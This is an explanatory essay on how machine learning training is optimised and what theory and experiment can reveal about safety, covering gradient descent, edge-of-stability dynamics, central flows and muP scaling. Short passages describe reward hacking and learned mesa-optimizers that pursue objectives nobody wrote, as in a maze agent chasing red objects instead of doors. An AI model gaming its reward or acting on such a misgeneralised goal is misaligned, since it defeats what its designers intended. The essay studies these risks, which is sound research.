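# Theory and experiment in understanding how machine learning systems are optimised, and what each can show about safety

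## Optimisation in machine learning and what it would mean to understand it

In machine learning, engineers choose a measure of success and an algorithm instead of writing the rules that the finished program follows. The algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does well by that measure. This is a form of optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are all made this way. Researchers do not yet know how far they can predict what the process will produce, whether by mathematics, by careful measurement or only by running it and looking. The question is most pressing when it concerns whether the finished system will be safe.

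In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current systems, the parameters are the strengths of connections between simple computing units, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a training run: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a task that defines the loss, and a rule for updating the parameters. Engineers can specify all four exactly and record every number that changes during training, but on the paper's account, training is still hard to understand because it is complex.

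### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model must predict a number *y* from a number *x*, and its only parameter is *w*, so that its prediction is *w* times *x*. The training data are two examples: when *x* is 1, *y* is 2, and when *x* is 2, *y* is 5. Take the loss to be the average of the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-5)^2\right]$$

Setting *w* to 2 fits the first example exactly and setting it to 2.5 fits the second, so no single value of *w* brings the loss to zero. The loss is lowest at *w* = 2.4, where it is 0.1.

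Gradient descent finds that compromise by small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the slope of the loss (the gradient), which here is $5w - 12$, multiplies it by a small number called the step size or learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, three steps go like this:

| Step | *w* | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −12 | 14.5 |
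| 1 | 1.2 | −6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −1.5 | 0.325 |

Every step halves the remaining distance to 2.4. But with a step size of 0.5, *w* jumps from 0 to 6, then to −3, then to 10.5, and the loss climbs from 14.5 to about 164. The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by the designer rather than learned in training, and in this example it determines whether training works.

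Computing the slope over millions of examples takes too much computation. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describe the usual remedy, stochastic gradient descent, which replaces the average over the whole dataset with the slope at one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. In the example above, if the random draws are the second data point, then the first, then the second again, *w* goes from 0 to 2.0, stays there, and then reaches 2.4. If all three draws are the first data point, *w* only reaches 0.976. The random version also doesn't settle. From 2.4, the next step lands on either 2.32 or 2.48, and both raise the loss slightly, which is why Higham and Higham prefer to leave "descent" out of the name. To help *w* settle, designers often shrink the step size as a run goes on. They also record the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its draws, because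 two runs that differ only in the seed can end in different places.

The loss in this example is a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss is a surface over billions of dimensions, with many separate low points and flat spots between them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that gradient descent is usually discouraged in classical numerical optimisation because it can be slow, depends on the step size and starting point, and easily gets stuck. Yet according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, practitioners seldom struggle to reduce the loss on their training data. Theory and practice are therefore somewhat at odds. Many different parameter settings also reach a low loss, so a low loss alone is not enough to identify which of them a run has found.

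Both training examples above came with a right answer. For many tasks nobody can supply one, so designers use reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Training usually aims to raise the expected return, which is the total reward averaged over chance. It still uses gradient steps, but the system's own actions now determine which situations it trains on next. The reward is also a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, so a system may score well in ways they did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

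### Three things called optimisation

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it does not look for ways to do so. A person searched through possible designs and chose one that worked. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to separate what someone has optimised a thing to do from what the thing itself optimises for, if anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it.

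Gradient descent meets that definition because it searches through parameter values and scores them by the loss. The model it produces may or may not meet it. An image classifier has low error because training selected it for low error, and in general it does no searching of its own. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best would be an optimiser in its own right, with an objective that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they warn that safety properties of the training algorithm may not carry over to it. Training can therefore minimise the loss without producing a system that tries to minimise it.

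Their paper is a conceptual analysis. The clearest planning system it cites, TreeQN, plans because its designers built planning in, and the paper describes the conditions under which training would produce an internal search as very poorly understood. It also doesn't settle whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to act on a coherent objective. A system could presumably behave in consistently harmful ways without any explicit search, so its safety cannot depend entirely on whether it meets the definition.

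The third process is the designers' own search. They try different step sizes, network widths, architectures and mixtures of data, compare the results and keep what works. The field's joke for this is "grad student descent", a phrase Kanjun Qiu used in an interview that Imbue published alongside the paper by Simon and colleagues. Qiu is chief executive of Imbue, an AI company that supports their work. Daniel Kunin, one of the paper's two lead writers, contrasted this with civil engineering, where engineers design the bridge itself and can work out how each choice affects whether it falls. The designer of a training run instead sets up the process that makes the product.

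This outer search also makes evidence about the inner one harder to interpret. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, two machine learning researchers, pointed out in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or one of its common variants can fit them. An optimiser that lowers the training error faster can then do worse on fresh data. In their view, gradient descent works because people have kept the models that happen to suit it, not because it has any special power to learn. If they are right, a theorem about gradient descent on arbitrary functions leaves out much of why it succeeds.

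### The alchemy dispute

Researchers doubted how much mathematics could explain about machine learning before today's networks existed. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, judged most learning algorithms too complex for formal analysis and expected the field to remain heavily empirical. He considered the field lucky in that its experimenters can control a wide range of factors.

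The matter became a public quarrel in December 2017. Rahimi, then at Google, and Recht had won an award for an older paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's leading conference, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange, explains that Rahimi was accusing the field of accumulating tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

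Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He also thought the attitude dangerous. The field had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would converge, and it had favoured methods with proofs instead. LeCun compared keeping to methods because one can prove things about them to looking for lost keys under the street light when one dropped them somewhere else.

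The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. In an addendum written the week after the talk, Rahimi and Recht said that by rigour they chiefly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that explain a phenomenon, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score went up.

LeCun's precedents support his claim about invention, but they are less help to someone who must vouch for a machine before switching it on. Even aviation is a mixed case in the account given in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Early designers worked by trial and error, and the Wright brothers moved ahead by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel and tabulating the results, well before a full theory existed. Their tables were roughly what Rahimi and Recht were asking for. But flight became a predictable branch of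 engineering only once aerodynamic theory had caught up.

In April 2026, more than eight years after the speech, Simon and colleagues wrote that engineers still train neural networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They wrote that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". The admission carries some weight because their paper is optimistic and argues that a theory, which they name learning mechanics, is now emerging.

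### What different kinds of evidence license

A guarantee is a statement that has been proved to hold whenever its assumptions do. In the one-parameter model, *w* is guaranteed to converge to 2.4 from any starting point if the step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 0.4, because each full gradient step multiplies the distance from 2.4 by $1 - 5\eta$. This guarantee covers infinitely many runs that nobody has tried. The proof assumes that the loss has a curvature of 5 everywhere. If the curvature varies, the conclusion may still hold, but this proof doesn't establish it.

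An average-case theory derives what typically happens. In the random version of the example, with a step size of 0.1 and three draws, there are eight equally likely sequences of draws. Their end points average exactly 2.1, the value that full gradient descent reaches. Seven of the eight runs finish between 2.0 and 2.48, and the unlucky run stops at 0.976. An average-case result therefore supports predictions about an ordinary run but not about the worst one. Simon and colleagues say that the work they favour prioritises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That is sensible for explaining learning but a limitation for safety, since a system can be excellent on average and still do something disastrous once in a million uses.

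Researchers also use empirical laws, which are regularities they have measured and fitted with a formula. The best known are scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss on new data falls along a smooth curve as designers add parameters, data or computing power. Simon and colleagues report that nobody can yet derive the steepness of these curves in advance across realistic settings. Researchers can use an empirical law to predict how systems of the same kind will behave within the range of the measurements and, with caution, slightly beyond it. Without a derivation, they can't tell where the law will stop holding.

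A single experiment can show that something happens, and so can disprove a universal claim, but it is poor evidence of how often the thing happens, or why. Biderman and colleagues collect cases in which findings changed with the random seed, or in which a behaviour seen in one model was missing from another trained on slightly different data. Rahimi and Recht reported a case in which they had misread the cause themselves. They had said in a talk that gradient descent is fragile, and gave as an example a network whose training broke after a small change in how the computer rounded numbers. A colleague traced the failure to a software bug, in which the change rounded one setting from 0.999 up to 1 and made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht stood by two other examples, in which adding up numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to a very different solution.

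Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities, in order of rising difficulty, as a test of understanding: forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, redirecting a run that is heading toward a bad result, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties one wants. They treat these as signs of understanding rather than proof of it, because a fitted curve can forecast a property that nobody can explain. Relying on such a forecast becomes a problem when the case that matters lies outside the data used to fit the curve, though a designer might otherwise be content with it.

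### Four claims about a training run

Someone responsible for a training run might want to assert four things about it, each harder to support than the one before.

The most modest claim is that *the run will be stable*, meaning that the loss will not blow up as it did with a step size of 0.5. In the one-parameter model, a line of algebra can show whether this is true. In a large network, an unstable run wastes money, but the failure is visible in the loss on the screen.

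The next claim is that *the loss will reach a given value*. Scaling laws are useful here, and Biderman and colleagues report that laboratories use them to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. But the loss is an average over many predictions, so two systems with equal loss could respond quite differently to a dangerous request.

The third claim is that the system will behave well on inputs like those tested. Testers can sample such inputs and count failures to estimate the failure rate, though a modest sample may contain no instance of a rare failure. Predicting the number of failures before training is much harder. Biderman and colleagues say that predicting loss is routine, and that extending such predictions to robustness and safety-relevant behaviour is the open challenge.

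The hardest claim to establish is that *the system will behave well on inputs unlike those tested, including when it is more capable*. The two training examples show why. The model that multiplies *x* by 2.4 comes close to both, and the rule "square *x* and add one" fits both exactly. For an *x* of 1.5 the two rules give 3.6 and 3.25, and this difference might not matter. For an *x* of 100 they give 240 and 10,001. More examples near 1 and 2 might distinguish the rules, but only if their outputs differ there.

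Sometimes training does not distinguish between two goals at all. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reach the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, so nobody can tell from the training record which goal the agent has learned. In a maze with a blue door and red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the wrong thing. Greater capability does not prevent this, because an agent that is better at finding its way will reach the red object sooner and in more kinds of maze.

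## Checking whether a theorem about gradient descent applies to a real network

Gradient descent is provably stable if the loss never curves too sharply for the step size. In the one-parameter model, the curvature was 5 everywhere, so gradient descent was stable at any step size below 0.4. A neural network's loss curves by different amounts in different places and directions, so anyone relying on the theorem has to find out how large the curvature becomes during training. Researchers who measured it found that the theorem's assumption typically fails at practical step sizes, but that the networks train well anyway.

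### The descent bound

The curvature in a given direction is the rate at which the slope changes along it. For a model with many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that one can treat separately, as if it were a model with one parameter, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, written $S$.

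Suppose the sharpness is at most $\beta$ everywhere. If the slope stayed constant, a step of size $\eta$ would lower the loss by $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient. But the slope changes along the way, and the change can cancel at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\eta^2$ times the same squared length. So after one step

$$L(w_{t+1}) \le L(w_t) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2$$

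This result is the descent lemma. For the first step of the one-parameter model, with $\beta = 5$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a slope of −12, it guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.075 × 144 = 10.8, and the loss does fall by exactly that amount, from 14.5 to 3.7. The guaranteed fall is largest when $\eta = 1/\beta$ and drops to zero when $\eta = 2/\beta$. According to *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022), many practitioners draw on this lemma when they pick an initial step size.

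If the loss is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, then every local minimum is a global minimum. With a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/\beta$, the gap between the loss after $T$ steps and the lowest possible loss is at most the squared distance from the start to the minimum, divided by $2\eta T$. For the three steps of the one-parameter model, this bound is 9.6, while the true gap was 0.225. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every convex loss whose curvature is at most $\beta$.

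Neural network losses are not convex, and without convexity the descent bound guarantees much less. Adding up the bound over many steps still shows that the gradients cannot all stay large, because the loss would then fall below zero, which is impossible for most losses. Gradient descent must therefore reach points where the loss is nearly flat, but these need not be good solutions. This weaker result still requires a step size below $2/\beta$.

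A quadratic loss, like that of the one-parameter model, gives the simplest example of what happens above the threshold, because its curvature $S$ is the same everywhere. Each step multiplies the parameter's distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta S$. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold $2/\eta$ is 200. If the curvature is 190, the multiplier is −0.9, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum, and after 50 steps its distance has shrunk to about 0.5% of the original. If the curvature is 210, the multiplier is −1.1. The distance then grows about 117-fold in 50 steps, and the loss, which depends on its square, grows almost 14,000-fold. On a quadratic with many parameters, curvature above the threshold in one direction is enough to make training diverge, even if the distance shrinks in all the others.

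### Sharpness in real networks

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness while they trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a step size of 0.01, its sharpness rose to 200. The parameters then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as on the quadratic with curvature 210. About 215 steps later, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike.

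On a quadratic, the loss would have kept growing. Here it came back down and continued to fall over the long run, despite many small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call the initial rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the phase that follows the edge of stability. They found the same pattern in eleven varieties of small network, with two common kinds of loss, and also in standard image networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and in a Transformer (the architecture behind today's chatbots) trained on text. In one run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new edge, 300.

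The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, a common choice for classification, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. It also rises less when the task is easy or the network is shallow or very wide, and it does not rise at all under one common idealisation of an infinitely wide network.

A designer could try to restore the guarantee by taking smaller steps. Cohen and colleagues calculated how much this would slow training for VGG, a standard image network. When they trained it with steps so small that the threshold never mattered, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout training would therefore require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster.

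At that faster setting, the descent bound gives no useful information. If the step size is 0.01 and the sharpness is 210, the bracket in the formula equals −0.05, so the bound is still true but allows the loss to fall steadily, stay the same or rise sharply. Proofs that training converges do not apply if they assume that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ or that the loss falls at every step.

Measuring the sharpness before training would not help either. VGG's sharpness starts at 6.3, below the threshold of 12.5 for a step size of 0.16, so that step size looks safe. The assumption holds at the start but fails later because training raises the sharpness. A smaller step size raises the threshold, but the sharpness can then rise further too.

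### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The quadratic approximation correctly predicts that the oscillation will start, but wrongly predicts that it will grow forever. Damian and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that curvature is the same everywhere. They kept one more term in the approximation of the loss, the one that describes how curvature changes from place to place.

Let $\bar w$ be the point around which the parameters oscillate, $u$ the sharpest direction, and $x$ the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

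$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xSu + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

$\nabla L(\bar w)$ is the gradient at the centre, which drives ordinary progress. The term $xSu$ produces the oscillation by pushing the parameters back towards the centre. When the sharpness is above $2/\eta$, they overshoot to a point further away on the other side. In the remaining term, $\nabla S$ points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so this term moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. Because $x^2$ is positive on both sides of the centre, every step adds to that movement, while the pushes along $u$ largely cancel.

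Two equations then describe the cycle. Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Let $\alpha = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S$, which measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let $b = \|\nabla S\|^2$, which measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. To a first approximation,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}b\,x_t^2\right)$$

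For illustration, take a step size of 0.01 with the invented values $\alpha = 100$ and $b = 20{,}000$. Ordinary descent then raises the sharpness by 1 per step, and oscillation lowers it by $100x^2$. If the sharpness starts at the threshold of 200 and the displacement at 0.01, the equations give:

| Step | Size of displacement | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 210 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 219 |
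| 25 | 0.143 | 220 |
| 30 | 0.298 | 203 |
| 35 | 0.146 | 171 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 172 |

For the first 20 steps the oscillation is too small to affect the sharpness, which climbs. When the displacement passes 0.1, the sharpness stops rising and then drops quickly. Once the sharpness falls below 200, the oscillation dies away and the sharpness starts to climb again. After a change of variables, the equations for the oscillation and the sharpness are the ones ecologists use for predators and prey.

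Damian and colleagues also proved that the real parameters stay close to a path on which the loss falls steadily and the sharpness never exceeds $2/\eta$, with an added oscillation that equations of this kind predict. They assumed that ordinary descent keeps raising the sharpness, that only one direction is near the threshold, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. The theorem covers only a stretch of training roughly as long as one such cycle.

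They then checked the assumptions numerically, which isn't always done for theorems about training. In two small image networks and a two-layer Transformer, the predictions followed the real loss and sharpness closely. In some other experiments, especially with logistic loss, the condition on higher derivatives failed, and they had to develop a more general version of the equations. When several directions became unstable together, the motion looked much more chaotic.

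Researchers can avoid such assumptions by choosing a function that is easier to analyse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function that behaves in the same way and rigorously analysed gradient descent on a large region of it. Their proof shows that gradient descent alone can produce this behaviour. But the proof applies only to the function they built, so a designer would still have to show that a real network resembles it.

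### Averaging over the oscillation

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, set themselves an easier problem than predicting every jump. They asked only where the parameters go on average. Averaged over a short stretch of training, the displacement $x$ is zero, so the oscillating term drops out of the gradient. The average of $x^2$, written $\sigma^2$, is not zero. The averaged parameters therefore follow the smooth path

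$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right]$$

To find $\sigma^2$ when one direction is unstable, they used the measured fact that the sharpness levels off at $2/\eta$. Along this path the sharpness changes at the rate $\eta\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\sigma^2 b$. Setting that rate to zero gives $\sigma^2 = 2\alpha/b$, which is 0.01 for the invented values above and corresponds to a typical displacement of 0.1. Putting this value back gives the central flow:

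$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \frac{\alpha}{b}\,\nabla S\right]$$

The added term removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The remainder still points downhill, so the loss along the central flow never rises. The observed loss is higher by about $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average, because the real parameters bounce between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs along its floor. A designer can therefore split a fluctuating loss into the loss along the central flow and the extra loss from the bouncing.

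When several directions are unstable, $\sigma^2$ becomes a matrix describing how strongly the parameters oscillate in each of them, which can be found by solving a more complicated problem of the same type. The average size of the jumps is still predictable even if individual jumps are erratic.

The derivation is informal. Jeremy Cohen, one of its two lead authors, labels the averaging step "Not rigorous!" in the slides for a May 2026 talk, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*. The derivation also assumes, based on experiments, that the sharpness levels off, so it cannot explain why this happens. That explanation still requires the feedback that Damian and colleagues analysed.

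Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. The feedback should operate in any smooth loss where the sharpness rises, whether or not the loss comes from a neural network. The rise itself seems characteristic of neural networks, but all of these analyses take it as given. In September 2026, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* still described the mechanism behind the rise as something several groups were looking for.

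### How well the predictions held

To test the central flow, Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran it alongside the real optimiser from the same starting point. They used three image architectures (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer), trained on part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence architectures (an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba), trained to sort. The flow's parameters generally stayed close to the real ones, and much closer than those of the standard approximation, which ignores oscillation. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the average size of the oscillations and, mostly, the network's outputs. The researchers plot the agreement for each run but do not summarise it in a single error figure.

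Agreement across six architectures is good evidence that the account captures something general. The agreement was worse with larger step sizes, with cross-entropy loss and with components that have sharp corners, such as the widely used ReLU unit. Very large spikes could also make the prediction inaccurate. At very large step sizes, the real run sometimes diverged partway through training, while the central flow never did. This is a serious gap for anyone who needs to know beforehand whether a run will be stable, because the method can track a successful run closely and still not predict that another will fail.

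The method also takes too much computation to use as a forecast. It requires repeatedly computing the sharpest directions and how their curvature changes, so the authors could test it only on small networks. They expect it to hold for larger ones because researchers have observed the edge of stability on much bigger datasets without noticeable differences. That is reasonable, but these experiments don't test it. They also can't show whether the sudden loss spikes in very large runs have the same cause as the small ones in the cycle above.

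### Adaptive optimisers

Engineers train most large models with Adam or a related adaptive optimiser, which changes its step sizes during training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended the theory to RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (carrying part of each step over into the next). RMSProp keeps a running average of each parameter's recent squared gradients and divides that parameter's step by the square root of the average. Engineers have long believed that this adapts the steps to the curvature, but it was unclear how, because the algorithm never measures curvature.

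The analysis begins with a simpler version of the optimiser that uses one step size for all the parameters. When that step is too large for the local sharpness $S$, the parameters oscillate. The oscillation makes the gradients larger, which raises the running average and shrinks the step. In equilibrium the step size is on average $2/S$, the largest that is stable at the current point, even though the optimiser never calculates $S$.

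This also changes what the designer's step-size setting does. At the edge of stability, it determines how strongly oscillation pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, where larger steps are possible, and no longer sets the step size directly. With this push removed from the paper's equations, the loss fell faster at first but more slowly later, because the parameters had moved into sharper regions that required smaller steps.

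Full RMSProp gives every parameter its own step size. These sizes eventually settle close to the solution of an optimisation problem that involves the Hessian. One part of that problem keeps the steps stable and as large as possible in a certain average sense, while another part slows progress. Removing the part that slows progress gave faster immediate progress in the paper's tests, so the theory suggests a possible improvement to the algorithm, though the paper does not present a finished one.

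The derivations don't cover full Adam or Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once. For full-batch gradient descent, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the standard form of momentum, at a typical setting of 0.9, raises the threshold from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$, and that the sharpness then rises to the higher value and stays there.

### Random batches

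Practical training also uses random batches. Under these conditions the sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches make it settle lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the gap by adding noise to the two equations above. For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of $x^2$ still has to equal $2\alpha/b$. But random batches now supply part of the oscillation, so the parameters reach that level of oscillation before the sharpness gets to the threshold. The sharpness settles below it by

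$$\Delta S = \frac{\eta\, b\, \sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. With the invented values used earlier and a noise variance of 40, the gap is 20 and the sharpness settles near 180. A batch four times as large has about a quarter of the noise variance, and the gap shrinks to 5. With the full dataset there is no noise and no gap.

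Liao and colleagues report that measured gaps matched the formula in several types of network trained on CIFAR-10. They also prove that the noisy equations track real training, under assumptions taken mostly from Damian and colleagues. One assumption they add limits the size of the noise, so the proof is least secure for very small batches, where the gap is largest.

Sharpness over the whole dataset may be the wrong thing to measure here. Each step of random-batch training uses the loss on one batch, and that loss has its own curvature. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work by Andreyev and Beneventano, who averaged the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient and found that this average, called batch sharpness, does settle at $2/\eta$. Momentum moves the threshold again, by an amount that depends on the batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of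 Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that with random batches the loss can keep oscillating for reasons unrelated to the stability limit. An engineer therefore can't tell from the oscillation alone that a run has reached that limit.

Researchers have explanations for several parts of the process of training a large language model with Adam on random batches, but no tested theory of how those parts work together.

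### What the path of training reveals about behaviour

Even a complete theory of this kind would reveal very little about how the finished system behaves. The central flow describes how the parameters move for a given loss. The same equations would apply whether a chatbot was trained to refuse dangerous requests or to comply with them. Cohen, Damian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. Their theory shows that the step size controls a penalty on sharpness, but not how that penalty affects what the network learns.

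Low sharpness is also not a known sign of a safe model. Damian and colleagues report that larger steps gave better results on new data in one standard setting, and they suggest reduced sharpness as a reason. But accuracy on new images of the same kind does not show that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim a connection between sharpness and generalisation.

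The work could still matter for safety because the step size affects which solution training finds as well as how fast it gets there. Doubling the step size halves the maximum sharpness, which rules out part of the parameter space. A designer who raises the step size to save money might therefore get a different model at the same loss. An accurate account of the path training takes would let researchers trace that difference to its cause, but they would still have to test both models to find out whether it affects anything they care about.

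Engineers could have measured the sharpness at the start of a run, found it well below the threshold, and concluded that the descent bound applied. The bound would have stopped applying once training raised the sharpness, although the worst visible result would have been an uneven loss curve. A safety guarantee could fail in the same way if it depends on a property that training changes, and the failure might be much harder to see.

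## Predicting a large training run from small ones

A large training run costs too much to repeat until the settings are right, so engineers experiment on small models and apply the results to the large one. One way is to derive, from the mathematics of very wide networks, how a setting such as the step size should change with the size of the network. Another is to train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to larger sizes. The derived rules give good settings and the fitted curves give good estimates of the final loss, but both are much less useful for predicting how the large model will behave.

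### What changes when a network gets wider

The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, show why it matters with a network small enough to work through by hand. The input is a single number *x*. Each of *n* hidden units multiplies it by a weight $U_i$, and the output adds up the results using a second set of weights $V_i$:

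$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i U_i x$$

Under the standard recipe, the $U_i$ start as random numbers of size about 1 and the $V_i$ as random numbers of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the initial output's size doesn't depend on *n*. One gradient step with a step size of 1 adds $\theta U_i$ to each $V_i$ and $\theta V_i$ to each $U_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the data and the loss. The output then changes by roughly $\theta x$ times the sum of the $U_i^2$, which is about *n*. The same step therefore changes the output by about $256\,\theta x$ at width 256 and about $4{,}096\,\theta x$ at width 4,096. A step size that works for the narrow network can make the wide one diverge.

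Dividing the step size by *n* prevents this, and the output then changes by about $\theta x$ at any width. But nearly all of that change comes from many tiny adjustments to the $V_i$. Each $U_i$ moves by only $\theta V_i/n$, which is about $\theta/262{,}000$ at width 4,096, so the values of the hidden units, called features, hardly change during training. In the limit of infinite width, they stay at their random starting values.

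Frozen features make the mathematics much easier. Simon and colleagues explain that the output then depends linearly on the changes in the parameters, so training behaves like linear regression. One function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel, determines how it goes:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

The kernel measures how much a step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a small step changes the prediction at $x$ by $\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - f(x_i))$. The one-parameter model has the kernel $K(x,x') = x x'$. The errors on its two examples start at 2 and 5, so with a step size of 0.1 the prediction at $x = 3$ rises by 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 5) = 3.6. This matches the first step in the earlier table, where *w* went from 0 to 1.2.

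In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the features change. At infinite width, with frozen features, the kernel stays the same, so theorists can calculate the function that training will reach, and its expected error on new data, without running the training. But real networks learn features, and Simon and colleagues note that the frozen-feature theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. The theory may be a better guide to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), because recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning.

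Features can also change at infinite width if the starting weights and step sizes are scaled differently. In the small example, let the $V_i$ start at about $1/n$, and use a step size of $1/n$ for the $V_i$ and $n$ for the $U_i$. One step now changes the output by about $2\theta x$ at any width, with half the change coming from each set of weights. Each $U_i$ moves by about $\theta$, so a wide network's features change as much as a narrow one's. According to Simon and colleagues, every scaling that lets the network train without exploding leads to one of these two limits, in which features either stay frozen or change. The recipe for the limit where features change is the maximal update parameterisation, or muP.

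### Carrying a step size from width 256 to width 4,096

The exact rule depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales the gradient, so each weight moves by an amount that depends mainly on the step size. A hidden unit adds up *n* weighted inputs, and if the weights move in a coordinated way, its value changes by about *n* times the step size. To keep that change constant as *n* grows, the step size for hidden weights must be proportional to 1/*n*. The embedding layer, which looks up a stored list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), has no such sum and can keep the same step size.

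Suppose an engineer finds that 0.004 works best at width 256. The new width is 16 times larger, and the exponents in *Tensor Programs V* give these settings:

| Weights | Step size at 256 | Step size at 4,096 | Variance of starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.004 | 0.004 | unchanged |
| Hidden | 0.004 | 0.00025 | divided by 16 |
| Output | 0.004 | 0.00025 | divided by 256 |

For the hidden weights, width times step size is 1.024 in both networks (256 × 0.004 and 4,096 × 0.00025), so a hidden unit changes by about the same amount per step in each. With stochastic gradient descent, the hidden step size would stay at 0.004, the input layer's would rise 16-fold and the output layer's would fall 16-fold. In a Transformer, muP also changes attention, the mechanism by which the network compares tokens with one another. The standard recipe divides the comparison scores by $\sqrt{d}$,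 where *d* is the number of entries in each vector compared, whereas muP divides them by *d*.

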